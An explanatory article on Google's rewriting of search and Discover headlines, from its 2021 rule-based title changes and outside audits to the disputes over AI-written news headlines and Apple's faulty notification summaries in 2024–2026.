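# The publisher and media backlash against Google's AI-rewritten headlines in Search

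## How Google chose the headlines in search results before 2026

In March 2026 the technology news site The Verge reported that Google was replacing some headlines in its ordinary search results with wording from a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce new text. Google confirmed the experiment and called it small. Editors and search specialists protested that they were losing control over their own headlines, a worry found throughout Columbia Journalism Review's *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (2026).

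By 2026, Google had been altering the titles of search results for more than a decade. It mostly shortened titles or replaced them with text already on the page or in links to it. This older practice, rule-based rewriting, caused one large dispute with site owners, in 2021, and search specialists have since tried several times to count how many titles it changes.

### One story, several headlines

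A result in Google Search usually consists of a clickable headline, the site's name and address, and a snippet, which is a short extract or description of the page. Google has called the clickable headline the title link since October 2021, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *New Google Help Docs On Titles & Descriptions With New Title Link* (2021). Google's help page for site owners, *Influencing your title links in search results*, describes the title link as often the main piece of information people use to choose a result. An impression is one showing of a result to one user. The click-through rate (CTR) is clicks divided by impressions, so a story with 1,000 impressions and 40 clicks has a CTR of 4%.

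Search engine optimisation (SEO) is the work of making pages easy to find and attractive in search results, and many newsrooms have SEO editors who do little else. According to Columbia Journalism Review, these editors follow changes in how Google ranks pages, and write headlines and page descriptions that suit search while trying to keep the publication's style.

Publishers write a separate headline for search mainly because search users scan for the words they typed. On the article page, a photograph and an opening paragraph can explain a playful headline, but a list of links gives much less context. Knight Lab's *SEO for news* (2013) gives the example of the airliner that came down in the Hudson River in 2009. "Pilot Takes Icy Plunge" is more fun to read, but "Plane Crashes Into Hudson River" has the words people search for. In *Top 5 News Headlines Every Article Should Have and Optimize*,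 Shehata (2024), a former head of audience development at the magazine group Condé Nast, warns that a purely descriptive title may rank well, attract few clicks, and then lose its place. He advises putting the searchable names first and the part that tempts the reader second.

Most articles therefore have several titles. *What Makes a Good SEO Headline for News Sites?* (Ngao, 2025) reports advice from Jessie Willms and Shelby Blackley, founders of the newsletter *WTF is SEO?*. They count five headlines that matter to Google. They suggest 70 to 90 characters for the on-page headline and 55 to 65 for the title element, which is the title a site writes into the page's code for browsers and search engines.

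Take an invented example. The Eastmere Courier, a local paper, reports that the town council has voted to close the swimming pool, and its editors write the following:

| Field | Text | Where readers normally see it |
|---|---|---|
| Title element | Eastmere Pool Closure: Council Votes to Shut Town's Only Pool After £2m Repair Bill - Eastmere Courier | Search results, browser tab |
| On-page headline (coded as H1) | Draining away: how a town lost the pool it built for itself | Top of the article |
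| og:title tag | "I taught three generations to swim here" | Posts on social networks |
| Link text | Council shuts pool | The paper's homepage |
| Subheading | What happens to swimming lessons | Halfway down the article |

The editors meant only the first of these for search. Google may use any of them.

### How Google builds a title link

No person at Google picks title links. The process is fully automated, and it starts when Google's crawler, the program that fetches web pages, reads the article. Google lists nine sources for the title link:

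- the title element
- the main title visible on the page
- heading tags such as H1
- the og:title tag
- other text that is large and prominent
- any other text on the page
- anchor text on the page, meaning the clickable words of its links
- the text of links elsewhere that point to the page
- WebSite structured data, code in which a site identifies itself to search engines

If a site blocks the crawler, Google can still list the page, and it then relies on what others have written in their links.

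The help page gives no weights for these sources. In practice, Google uses the title element by default and departs from it when its systems detect a fault. For example, if a template fails and leaves only the site's name, Google adds text from a heading. If a university's title element still reads "2020 admissions criteria" but the visible headline has been updated to 2021, Google uses the newer year. If three seasons of a television show share one title, Google adds the season number from the headline. Google may also change the title when the title element and the article are in different languages or scripts, and it may omit the site's name where the result already displays it.

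Other faults require more judgement, especially when a title may not describe its page accurately. In Google's own example, a shop page's title lists teddy bears and polar bears although the stock keeps changing, and Google might shorten it to "Stuffed animals". News sites have similar problems. Ngao's list of common newsroom mistakes includes running a recurring feature, such as "Today's crossword", under the same headline every day.

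The Courier's title element has 102 characters, far more than a results page has room for. Google can cut it off, leaving "Eastmere Pool Closure: Council Votes to Shut Town's Only…". It can show only the part it considers most relevant, "Council Votes to Shut Town's Only Pool", or drop the name of the paper. It can also ignore the title element and show the on-page headline, "Draining away: how a town lost the pool it built for itself". The Courier wrote every word of that headline, but it mentions neither Eastmere nor the council, so someone searching for news of the Eastmere pool has to guess the town from the name of the paper.

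Rule-based rewriting can also produce a false title from existing text. Suppose the Courier keeps one page on the pool and updates it, and an article from last year still links to that page with the words "Pool saved from closure". Google can take titles from link text, so those words could appear above a report that the pool is closing. *Title Tag Rewrite Algorithm Update* (Bednar, 2021), a post on the blog of the SEO agency RankScience, showed a similar case from 2021, in which a title link gave a starting price of £12.03 when the correct price was £12.76. The wrong figure appeared in old link text on other pages.

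A publisher who dislikes the outcome has few remedies. Google says that it cannot change title links by hand for individual sites. The publisher can edit the page and wait for Google to fetch it again, but according to the help page this may take a few days to a few weeks, which is too late for a story about a council vote. There is no setting to refuse a replacement, as Search Engine Journal's *Google Tested AI Headlines In Discover. Now It's Testing Them In Search* also observed about the documentation in 2026. Search Engine Roundtable's *Changes To Some Of The Google Search Help Documentation* noted that Google had changed the help page's title, "Control your title links in search results", by replacing "Control" with "Influencing".

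### The quarrel of 2021

In January 2012, Google told site owners that one title might not suit every search, so its algorithms generated alternatives to match the query (Google, 2012). Its tests showed that these could substantially raise the click-through rate. For years afterwards, Google changed titles so sporadically that many site owners did not notice.

That ended in mid-August 2021. Search Engine Journal traced the first reports of a "massive" rewrite to 16 August. Ray, an SEO executive, tracked a set of queries from 13 to 21 August. *Is Google Showing Different Organic Titles in August 2021?* (Ray, 2021) reports that Google was replacing title elements with on-page headlines, inserting site section names, adding dates or numbers at the front, and sometimes using image file names. In one rank-tracking database, the average title in mobile results shrank from 55.6 to 53.9 characters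 on 17 August.

Google confirmed the change about a week later. Search Engine Journal's *Google Confirms Update to Generating Web Page Titles* reproduces much of the announcement by Danny Sullivan, Google's spokesman on search. Google would generally show the same title for a page whatever the query, and would make more use of text that visitors could see on the page, especially the main headline. It would still use a page's title element more than 80% of the time. Sullivan said searchers preferred the new titles in Google's tests, but gave no figures. The change applied worldwide and in all languages. It did not affect how Google ranked pages, Search Engine Roundtable reported.

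The first complaint was that many of the new titles were wrong or made no sense. The White House page about President Joe Biden appeared under a title that called him vice president, until Google restored the original. A cruise line's title began in the middle of a sentence, and some Amazon product pages had titles such as "Did you mean backpack". Search Engine Land's *Will Google change this title?* expressed doubt that searchers preferred results like the Biden one. Bednar also relayed the case of the marketing company WordStream, whose "Free Keyword Tool" page Google retitled "Learn More About The FREE Keyword Tool", making it look like an article about the tool. The page's click-through rate fell by 37%, and WordStream rewrote its on-page headline to get a better title from Google.

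Site owners also objected to having no say in the titles Google displayed. Wordtracker's *Google details why Page Titles might be changed* pointed to companies whose wording has to pass lengthy approvals because of legal liability. Google's system could replace a title even after a lawyer had cleared it.

Sullivan replied partly that people had misremembered the past, since Google had always changed some title elements. But he also responded to the request for control. According to Search Engine Roundtable, he suggested that each site might protect a few titles, perhaps five to ten, through Search Console, Google's free tool for site owners. The protection would expire after a time so that nobody could lock in a bad title by accident. The current help page lists no such option.

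On 17 September 2021, Google (2021) announced that it had refined the system in response to feedback and now used title elements around 87% of the time, up from around 80%. Most of the examples on today's help page, including those about admissions criteria and stuffed animals, first appeared in that post. They make a fair case for not always using the title element, but they are easy cases because, for example, the university did not want the old year in its title. Bednar objected that many of the worst rewrites had replaced titles that had none of the faults Google described. Others were more patient. One specialist quoted by Search Engine Land thought that the launch had been imperfect but that things would improve.

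It is less clear whether Google really stopped fitting titles to the query. The help page still advises owners who find a changed title to consider whether it is "a better fit for the query". Harry Clarkson-Bennett, SEO director at The Telegraph, argues in Search Engine Journal's *How And Why Google Rewrites Your Hard-Earned Headlines* that Google picks titles query by query. He infers this from the names of metrics associated with leaked Google documents, which are weak evidence of what the system does. However, the software company Ahrefs found in 2021 that Google changed titles about equally often for popular searches and for rare, specific ones. If Google tailored titles to each query, it would probably change them more often for the specific searches. This test is indirect, though, and nobody seems to have settled the matter by comparing the same pages across many queries.

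### How often Google changed titles

Google's 87% figure implies that about one title in eight came from somewhere other than the title element. Outside audits, which compared the title elements of many pages with the title links Google showed for them, found much higher shares of mismatches. The two most cited audits are Zyppy's *Google Rewrites 61% of Page Title Tags [SEO Study]*, from Cyrus Shepard's SEO firm, and *How Often Does Google Change Title Tags and Why?*, by the SEO consultant McAlpin (2025). *6 Important Insights About Title Tags (953,276 Pages Studied)* (Pecánek, 2021) reported the Ahrefs data, and Wix's *Why is Google rewriting so many titles in the search results?* (2022) used data from another software company, Semrush. McAlpin's appears to be the most recent sizable audit.

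| Source | Date | Sample | Share of titles changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | September 2021 | Google's own results; method unpublished | About 13% |
| Pecánek | Published November 2021 | 953,276 pages in the top ten results | 33.4%, ignoring small differences |
| Wix | January 2022 | Semrush search data; size not given | 65% on desktop, 62% on mobile |
| Zyppy | First quarter of 2022 | 80,959 titles from 2,370 sites, desktop results | 61.6% |
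| McAlpin | First quarter of 2025 | 24,886 results, mostly on health, law and finance | 76.04% |

Much of the spread comes from what each party counts as a change. Google said in August 2021 that "content from HTML title tags" supplied most titles. That wording probably still covers a title that has lost its last few words or the site name, but a strict audit would count that title as changed. This is an inference, since Google has not published its rule, but the audits support it. Pecánek ignored differences in punctuation and added brand names, and got a rewrite rate of 33.4%. He wrote that exact matching would have produced a much higher rate. According to Wix, roughly 40% of rewrites kept at least 80% of the original title, and many only swapped a dot for a dash.

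McAlpin's 76% shrinks in the same way. In 63% of the changed titles, Google removed a brand name, such as "Mayo Clinic" from "High-protein diets: Are they safe? - Mayo Clinic". Excluding those leaves about 28% of all titles changed in some other way, though the true figure may be higher because a title can lose both its brand name and other words. That is close to Pecánek's result and still about twice Google's.

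Differences in sampling may explain the rest of the gap. Google was describing its results as a whole, while the auditors chose particular pages and searches. Zyppy looked up each page with a "site:" search, which few ordinary readers use and which restricts results to one website; Shepard thought the real rate was probably higher. About 85% of McAlpin's results concern health, law or finance, and none of the audits reports a separate rate for news. McAlpin's account is also inconsistent. On his own page, he describes analyzing the first 50 pages of results for each keyword, but in his summary in Search Engine Land's *Google changed 76% of title tags in Q1 2025*, he describes analyzing only the top 20 results. He also gives the share of original wording that survived as 35% in one place and about 60% in another.

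The rise from 61% to 76% is weak evidence that Google was rewriting titles increasingly often, although McAlpin reads it that way, because the two audits used different pages and methods. Google had also changed how it treated brand names between the audits. Search Engine Roundtable lists a March 2023 report that Google was showing fewer of them in titles, and that change alone could account for much of the rise. The clearest evidence of a real increase is older and covers only a few months. Pecánek compared pages whose title elements stayed the same between June and September 2021 and found that Google was 33% more likely to rewrite them in September than in June.

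The audits also give limited information about where the new words came from. Pecánek found that when Google did not use the title element, it used the H1 headline 50.76% of the time and other headings in a few per cent of cases, which left 45.91% unexplained. Based on a few examples, he suspected that Google was combining text from several parts of the page. McAlpin lists a page titled "Our Products" that became "Organic Protein Powder - Plant-Based Formula", but does not report whether that phrase appeared on the page. This missing information became important in 2026, when people argued over how new the AI headlines were.

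None of these percentages measures harm. The audits compare two strings of text, so they count Google's correction of an out-of-date year as one change, and also count a title that gives a president a lower office as one change. A small change can also be a serious error. If the Courier's headline said that the council had voted not to close the pool, Google could drop only the "not" and the new title would still score above 90% for similarity. Measuring harm would require asking readers whether the new title was accurate, or comparing clicks on the same page under both titles, and none of the audits did either. The bad examples collected in 2021 prove that serious errors happened, but they can't show how often, because people shared them for being striking. WordStream did measure clicks and found a 37% drop, but only on a single page.

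## AI-written news headlines on phones, December 2024 to January 2026

The first headlines written by a language model that publishers disputed appeared on phones. In December 2024 Apple's software began summarizing news alerts for British iPhone owners, and a year later Google was putting new titles on stories in its news feed. Earlier rule-based rewriting mostly reused existing text, but a language model can produce a claim that appears nowhere in the article.

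### Apple's summaries of news alerts

Apple Intelligence, Apple's collection of AI features, launched in the UK in December 2024. It can condense several alerts from one app into a single notification. Within days, some iPhone owners saw a notification from BBC News that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, the man accused of murdering the health insurance executive Brian Thompson in New York, had not shot himself. The notification also covered Syria and South Korea, and those parts were accurate, according to BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*. A reader who checked either of those parts would have had more reason to trust the claim about Mangione.

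The BBC's real alert was about an "angry outburst outside court" by Mangione, whom it called a "CEO shooting suspect", according to BBC News' *Apple urged to withdraw 'out of control' AI news alerts*. Apple's software apparently combined the man and the shooting into an event that never happened. A November error involved less invention: the New York Times had reported that the International Criminal Court had issued an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, and the summary read "Netanyahu arrested". A ProPublica journalist posted a screenshot of it, which the BBC could not verify.

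In a blog post titled *14th December 2024*, Willison (2024) wrote that, as he understood it, a small Apple model produced the summaries on the phone itself. If so, nobody at Apple or the BBC could have read the false alert before the phone's owner did. He concluded that leaving headline summaries to a language model without human review was irresponsible.

The BBC complained to Apple that week. Apple did not respond until Monday 6 January 2025, according to Silicon Republic's *Apple to update AI feature after BBC issues complaint*. On the Friday before, its software had produced two more false alerts under the BBC's name. One said Luke Littler had won the PDC World Darts Championship hours before he did, and the other said the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. Apple replied that the summaries were optional and still in beta testing. It promised an update within weeks to make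 clearer which text was a summary. An icon already marked the grouped notifications.

Critics wanted more than a clearer label. Former Guardian editor Alan Rusbridger and Britain's National Union of Journalists called on Apple to remove the product, which Rusbridger said was "clearly not ready". Vincent Berthier of the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders objected that labelling "just transfers the responsibility to users", who would have to check the news for themselves. That seems right, because readers can learn from a label who wrote a sentence but not whether it is true. A label would have helped the BBC more, since it was worried about what appeared in its name.

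On 16 January, ten days after its first reply, Apple disabled the summaries for news and entertainment apps in a test version of its next iPhone software but kept them for other apps, according to MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025). By then, journalists and others had also reported faulty summaries of alerts from Sky News and the Washington Post. Apple said publicly only that it was working on improvements for a future update. An analysis in BBC News' *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* called this a rare U-turn and attributed it to the damage done by spreading misinformation beside the logos of organisations that depend on being trusted. The BBC was itself a party to the dispute.

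Berthier wanted the feature to stay off until there was "zero risk" of an inaccurate headline, a condition no developer could have met. Jonathan Bright of the Alan Turing Institute, a British AI research institute, pointed out that firms had no systematic way to guarantee accuracy apart from human oversight.

Apple brought the summaries back in a test version on 22 July 2025, as MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025) reported, and released them to all users with iOS 26 that autumn. This time it asked users to choose which categories of app to include. It placed a red warning beside the news option, which AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26* quotes: "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines." Every news summary now appears in italics with the words "Summarized by Apple Intelligence".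 The first time a user gets one, the phone offers a button to turn the summaries off, according to 9to5Mac's *Here’s what Apple Intelligence summarized news notifications look like on iOS 26*.

The summaries themselves may have improved too. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new* describes one person's experience, in which wrong summaries fell from about one a week across all apps to none he could recall with the new version. He also found no reports of new controversies. TechRadar's *I’ve disabled this iOS 26 Apple Intelligence feature* reported in January 2026 that summaries still went wrong, although it was discussing notifications in general. According to Apple's *iPhone User Guide* for iOS 27, the 2026 version, users can still get summaries and choose which notifications to condense.

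Some distortions would be hard to notice in any single alert. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) tested Apple's model on 200 generated news stories. The summaries mentioned the main person's ethnicity 53% of the time when the person was White, 64% when Black, and over 80% when Hispanic or Asian. Each summary could be accurate, so a reader who followed Apple's advice to verify the information would find no error.

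### Short headlines in Google Discover

Google Discover is a personalised feed of stories in Google's phone app and on the home screens of many Android phones. Users don't type a query, so a story has little more than a headline and a picture to attract them. In July 2025, some users in the US began to see AI summaries in place of a single publisher's headline and logo, according to *Google discover ai summaries ios android*, a report by The Verge. By December, Discover also had AI headlines.

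Hollister (2025), an editor at The Verge, found the AI-written headlines in his own feed. His article, *Google is experimentally replacing news headlines with AI clickbait nonsense*, described what looked like an attempt to reduce every story to four words or fewer. Other outlets recognised their work among his examples. PC Gamer's *Google's toying with nonsense AI-made headlines on articles like ours* and 9to5Google's *Google Discover makes messy AI headlines a ‘feature’ because they ‘perform well’* showed the outlets' own headlines next to Google's.

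| Outlet | Original headline (longer ones cut) | AI headline | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ars Technica | "…looks like a console, but don't expect it to be priced like one" | Steam Machine price revealed | Invented fact |
| PC Gamer | "…Baldur's Gate 3 players discover how to build an army of unkillable kids…" | BG3 players exploit children | Lost qualification |
| 9to5Google | "Don't buy a Qi2 25W wireless charger hoping for faster speeds…" | Qi2 slows older Pixels | Near-reversal of meaning |
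| Wccftech | "…Outsells The Entire NVIDIA RTX 50 Series On Popular German Retailer" | AMD GPU tops Nvidia | Lost qualification |
| The Verge | "How Microsoft's developers are using AI" | Microsoft developers using AI | Lost the point of the story |

Valve had not yet announced a price for the Steam Machine, its gaming computer. Ars Technica had only warned readers not to expect it to be priced like a console, so the announcement in Google's headline was false.

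The children in the Baldur's Gate 3 headline are video game characters. People who recognise "BG3" can probably work that out, but to anyone else the headline reads as an accusation against real people. Google's AMD headline left out that AMD's graphics cards had outsold Nvidia's at one German shop in a single week, so it could be mistaken for news of a faster chip.

The charging example is harder to classify. Qi2 is a wireless charging standard, and Pixels are Google's own phones. 9to5Google had argued that the faster Qi2 chargers typically make little difference, but Google's system turned this into a claim of harm, that Qi2 makes older phones slower.

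Some headlines were baffling. "Schedule 1 farming backup" was the headline for a PC Gamer story about a developer who would have turned Schedule 1 into a farming game if the Steam store had rejected it. Others were acceptable but dull, such as "Hyundai, Kia gain share". Hollister picked striking examples from one feed, so they show what kinds of error occurred but not how often.

The Steam Machine headline especially annoyed PC Gamer because Google's own rules discourage sites from putting "release date revealed" above articles that reveal no date, and sites that do it risk a lower ranking. The Decoder's *Google AI rewrites news headlines for its Discover feed* also noted that Google's guidelines for Discover reject clickbait. In February 2026, Google (2026) announced an update to the systems that choose articles for Discover, meant partly to reduce "sensational content and clickbait". Hollister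 had found that Google left some human-written clickbait unchanged, including a Screen Rant headline about a free game download when there was only one code to win.

Few readers were likely to see Google's disclosure that it was using AI. Apple's icon had appeared on the notification itself, but Google's notice, "Generated with AI, which can make mistakes", appeared only when a reader tapped "See more" to open the longer summary. Anyone who scrolled past the story or went straight to the article would miss it. Readers who saw the notice could not tell whether it applied to the headline, the summary or both, while the publisher's name was visible next to the headline. Tom's Guide's *Google is using AI to rewrite headlines* recalled Apple's retreat and predicted that readers would blame the outlet for a misleading headline.

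### From experiment to feature

In December, Google spokesperson Mallory Deleon called the headlines "a small UI [user interface] experiment for a subset of Discover users". Deleon said Google was testing a design that changed "the placement of existing headlines" so that people could digest the details of a topic before exploring links. Android Authority's *Google is replacing Discover news headlines with laughably awful AI-generated titles* (2025) took this to mean that a wide release was unlikely, at least in that form. Android Authority also asked Google whether outlets could opt out, but had not received an answer by publication. Hollister thought enough backlash would probably stop the project.

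On 23 January 2026, about seven weeks after Hollister's first article, his *Google won't stop replacing our news headlines with terrible AI* (2026) reported that Google now called the headlines part of a feature that "performs well for user satisfaction". Google gave no figures and declined an interview. Outsiders can't evaluate the claim without knowing what Google measured. A reader might be satisfied with the headline "Steam Machine price revealed" without opening the article and learning that it gives no price.

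By then Google had dropped the limit of about four words, and Hollister saw fewer absurd headlines. More stories also appeared under the publishers' own headlines, though Google often cut these short. Some of the longer AI headlines were still inaccurate. In January 2026 a Google headline announced the arrival of the ASUS ROG Ally X, a handheld games device that had gone on sale in 2024.

In other cases Google attached a headline to the wrong story. One card promoted Leia's 3D screen technology but linked to a TechRadar article about a different company. Hollister suspected that Google had confused the TechRadar article with a CNET story. 9to5Google found an article about an Anker power bank under a headline about another product. Longer headlines would not have prevented these mistakes, because Google's system had grouped the wrong stories together.

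Hollister also received some of the AI headlines as push notifications. When he tapped them, they opened Google's chatbot, Gemini, which tried to summarise the news.

### A headline for a topic or for an article

Google denied that it was rewriting headlines. It called these items "trending topics", and its spokesperson Jennifer Kutz said the feature helped people explore topics covered by several sites. She said the "overview headline" drew on information from across those sites and was "not a rewrite of an individual article headline". This explanation fits Google's December statement fairly well if "placement" meant moving the publishers' headlines further inside the card and putting a title for the whole topic above them.

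The design of the cards partly supports Google, as Android Authority's *Does this headline even matter?* (2026) explained. Suppose that the invented Eastmere Courier and eleven other outlets report that the town's swimming pool will close. A card might show up to three outlets' icons and the words "Eastmere Courier +11", then a photograph from the Courier and an AI headline. Each part leads somewhere different:

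- The words "Eastmere Courier +11" open a list of all the stories under their original headlines.
- The AI headline opens an AI summary.
- The photograph opens the Courier's article.

The card also lacks the Follow button that appears on a single outlet's story. An attentive user could therefore recognise a topic card, and could find the Courier's real headline with one tap. But someone who reads the AI headline and taps the photograph goes straight to the Courier's article, and has good reason to think the Courier wrote the headline.

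In the best-known case from January, Google put the headline "US reverses foreign drone ban" on a card that linked to an article by Jim Fisher of PCMag. Fisher had written that the ban had not been dropped, and had warned readers that misleading headlines elsewhere could suggest a reversal. The Commerce Department had abandoned its own proposed restrictions, but only because the Federal Communications Commission had already acted and made them redundant.

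A picture caption in Hollister's article says the false headline appeared above other outlets' stories as well as PCMag's, so Google may be right that this title was based on several sites. The system might have picked up the false claim from the reports Fisher was correcting, but nobody outside Google can confirm that. The result was still bad for PCMag, because the card used its name to promote the mistake its article had debunked. Fisher said this made him feel "icky". He thought Google should use the human headline or the summaries that publishers already supply to search engines.

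Columbia Journalism Review reported that the AI headlines often linked to just one story. It gave no count, and some of those cards may have had a longer list of stories behind the outlet's name. If a card has only one story, Google's defence fails, because there is no wider topic and the AI headline replaces the publisher's.

Even when Google groups stories correctly, its AI summary may not be relevant to all of them. Press Gazette reported an example from Agius, a speaker at a London event on news SEO, who had seen this happen with several publishers' stories about one celebrity. One story was about her outfit, another about a dig at Ben Affleck, and another about her relationship with her daughter. Google responded that users could open the full list of links. This helps readers who want to look further, but not a publisher whose story appears under a description of someone else's.

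Columbia Journalism Review still described the Discover headlines in the present tense on 16 April 2026, which seems to be the latest dated account of them in use. It is unclear whether Google has changed them since.

Apple suspended its news summaries about five weeks after the BBC complained, whereas Google made its headlines permanent about seven weeks after The Verge's first report. Google cited user satisfaction. In Apple's case, the BBC's analysis pointed to the harm done by the errors, but neither company explained why it judged the risk as it did. Apple's summaries eventually returned with a choice for users and a visible label. Publishers who saw their headlines change in Google Search in March 2026 had no such precedent from Google, which had recently described one set of AI headlines as a small experiment and then kept them.

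## What Google changed in Search, as reported in March 2026

The Verge published Hollister's *Google Search is now using AI to replace headlines* on 20 March 2026. Hollister, who had earlier reported the AI headlines in the Discover feed, wrote that over the previous few months several colleagues had come across titles in Google's results that nobody at The Verge had written. These titles appeared in ordinary search results, the traditional "10 blue links". Google confirmed that it was testing generative AI on the titles of search results.

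### Two stories from The Verge

Hollister's article describes two of the rewrites. In one, The Verge had headlined its test of Cluely, an AI tool, "I used the 'cheat on everything' AI tool and it didn't help me cheat ...". Google showed only "'Cheat on everything' AI tool".

The shortened headline leaves out that a journalist tried the product and it failed. Hollister thought it sounded almost like an endorsement. That may be a little strong, since the headline contains no praise, but a reader could easily expect a product page or a neutral description. Someone deciding whether to pay for Cluely couldn't tell from the headline that this result was the critical one.

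In the other story, *Microsoft is rebranding Copilot in the most Microsoft way possible* (August 2024), Warren reported that Microsoft was about to rename the paid business version of Copilot, its AI assistant. Google's title for the story was "Copilot Changes: Marketing Teams at it Again".

Here Google dropped the name of the company and the fact that the story was about a name. "Changes" could also mean new features or a higher price. Google kept the joke, but a reader can't tell whose marketing teams are at it or what they are doing again. A plain headline can be more specific, as in Neowin's coverage of Warren's report, *Microsoft is reportedly making more branding changes for Copilot business services*, which gives the company, the kind of change and the product.

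The capital letters may have made the headline easier to misread. Brodie Clark, an SEO consultant quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Google Tests AI Headlines, Rolls Out Spam Update*, complained that formatting, such as capitalizing every word, sometimes obscured the meaning. Microsoft also sells a workplace chat program called Teams, so "Marketing Teams" beside "Copilot" could pass for a product name. Warren's article avoids this confusion by putting "marketing teams" in lower case.

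Neither of Google's titles is false, though. Hollister wrote that the changed headlines seemed to be "few and far between" and were "downright tame" next to those in Discover. That same week, he had read in Discover that the PlayStation Portal, a handheld games device, was getting a 1080p streaming mode, when it was getting a mode with a higher bitrate. His worry was where the Search test might lead.

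### Cases from other sites

Google told The Verge that it was also changing the titles of other websites, including some that aren't news sites, but no site other than The Verge seems to have published a confirmed example of its own. 9to5Google's *Google Search test replaces headlines and website titles with AI* relied on The Verge's two cases, although 9to5Google had found plenty of its own headlines rewritten in Discover. heise online's *Google rewrites headlines in search results with AI* (2026) describes a quick check from Germany on 22 March, in which Google returned both articles under their original headlines. heise online noted that Google might be showing the new titles only in certain regions or to certain users.

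Some coverage used examples from Discover instead. EMARKETER's *Google rewrites search headlines with AI, raising identity and SEO risks* uses "Qi2 slows older Pixels", the Discover headline for a 9to5Google article about wireless chargers, to illustrate the problem. The false headline about the US drone ban is also easy to mistake for a Search example, because Hollister mentions it in his article on Search. He includes it for comparison and correctly attributes it to Discover.

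The mix-up matters because the Discover headlines included plain falsehoods, and the two known Search titles did not. *Google's AI-Generated Headlines in Search Results Spark Misinformation Concerns* (2026), an entry in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's (OECD) database of AI incidents, classifies the Search test as having directly caused harm by spreading misinformation. The entry's summary is labelled "AI generated", and a notice on the page warns readers not to take it for the OECD's official view. The Verge's two cases don't support the claim, because the titles left out something important but nobody has identified a reader who came away believing something untrue.

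### Google's account of the test

Three Google spokespeople told The Verge that the experiment was "small" and "narrow" and that Google had not approved it for a fuller launch, but they would not say how small it was. They said the idea was to "identify content on a page" that would make a useful and relevant title for the user's search. Jennifer Kutz said the goal was "better matching titles to users' queries and facilitating engagement with web content".

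Google also presented the test as routine. It runs tens of thousands of live traffic experiments, which try out possible changes on real searches. Most of these changes presumably never launch, so a test is weak evidence that a launch will follow. Hollister responded by pointing to what had happened with the Discover "experiment".

Google confirmed that the test used generative AI, but Mallory De Leon said that anything Google launched based on the test "would not be using a generative model". Google did not explain how it would replace titles without one. It may have wanted to use an LLM to learn what sort of title works for which search, and then build a simpler system that picks such titles from text already on the page. This is a guess, but it would fit Google's talk of identifying content rather than writing it.

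Google's five-word version of the Cluely headline is a continuous piece of The Verge's original, with the first letter capitalized. A system with no generative model, able only to cut words, could have done the same damage.

By April, Google was referring to the experiment in the past tense and had told Columbia Journalism Review that it had no plans to roll out the feature.

### No label

Google did not disclose that it had rewritten the titles, according to The Verge. Search lacked even the half-hidden notice that Discover had, so most people would have assumed that The Verge had written "Marketing Teams at it Again".

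Google did not disclose its rule-based rewrites either, but those mostly kept some of the publisher's own text, so readers who were wrong about who wrote a headline were usually harmed less.

Google told neither publishers nor readers about individual changes. Search Engine Journal advised publishers to check by hand whether their headlines appeared as written, because no tool would show them. A newsroom would have to search for its stories one at a time and compare each result with the original headline, and it could still miss changes that appeared only in searches it hadn't tried.

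Search Engine Journal also reported that, in the same week, Google added a code to its documentation that forums and question-and-answer sites can use to label posts written by an AI model. Google recommends the code but doesn't require it.

### Where the Copilot wording came from

Hollister wrote that an AI had created the Copilot title "out of whole cloth". Search Engine Journal reported that the phrasing did not appear anywhere in the article, but Google told Columbia Journalism Review in a statement that an LLM had generated the headline from text on the article page.

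Google's title appears to come from the subheading directly below the headline of Warren's story, which contains every word of the title. The subheading begins "The marketing teams are at it again" and includes the phrase "prepare for some confounding Copilot changes". The model moved "Copilot changes" to the front, put a colon after it, and added "marketing teams at it again", leaving out "the" and "are".

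Search Engine Journal was wrong about the phrasing, except in the narrow sense that those seven words never appear in that order. Hollister was right that nobody at The Verge had written the headline. The words had come from where Google said they did, and the model had invented only their arrangement.

This also explains why the title was so hard to follow. Google used the subheading without the headline, where readers would have learned that Microsoft was rebranding Copilot. Whoever wrote the subheading expected people to have read the headline first, so they skipped those facts and went straight to the joke.

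A title can be inaccurate even if every word in it comes from the page. Suppose the invented Eastmere Courier publishes a story with "Council Votes to Shut Town's Only Pool" in its title element and the subheading "What happens to swimming lessons". An LLM could combine the two into "Council Votes to Shut Swimming Lessons", even though the council never held such a vote and the lessons might simply move to a pool in the next town. A system that can only shorten text has fewer ways to make this kind of error.

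It is less certain that generative AI was involved in the Cluely title. According to heise online, Google admitted changing both headlines with AI, but The Verge reported Google's confirmation only for the test in general, and the statement to Columbia Journalism Review appears to concern the Copilot story. Google's older system could have produced the same five words by trimming both ends of the headline.

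### How new this was

Nick Heer, who writes the technology blog Pixel Envy, argued that Google had been rewriting headlines for years and did not understand why people were only now getting upset. His post, *In a 'Test', Google Is Automatically Rewriting News Headlines*, cited the audit that found 76% of titles changed. He called the new titles "extremely poor reflections" of the articles and found the practice frustrating, but could not see how the test meaningfully differed from what came before.

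Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Using AI to Create Title Links on SERP* (2026) also called the practice "not new". The writer, who used to work at the website builder Wix, had seen many site owners write an irrelevant title element or none, and thought Google's titles could help them. The writer also wondered how many of the replaced titles people were complaining about had themselves been written by AI. This defence of AI titles is reasonable for a small shop's website but not for a newsroom that employs people to write headlines, and the writer agreed that news headlines should be left to journalists.

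Hollister had edited technology news for 15 years, with close attention to SEO, and had never before seen Google replace a headline in search results with one it had written itself. He had seen it cut off the beginning or end of a headline, or show the on-page headline when The Verge had supplied a different one for search. Google had recently shortened the headline of his own article about a Disney robot, *I met Olaf*, showing only one of the two halves joined by a dash. 9to5Google agreed with him, calling it "very abnormal" for Search to rewrite an entire headline.

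The 76% figure is weak support for Heer's side because much of it comes from removed brand names. But Hollister's list of familiar changes is too short. In 2021, Google was already using image file names and old link text as titles, though nobody had written them as headlines.

Hollister's two examples also fall into different categories by his own test. The Cluely title is a headline with its beginning and end cut off, which is one of the changes he called familiar. The Copilot title, which is seven words long, is the only published evidence of a new method. An LLM took a sentence apart and built a headline from the pieces, which Google's older system was not known to do with a news story.

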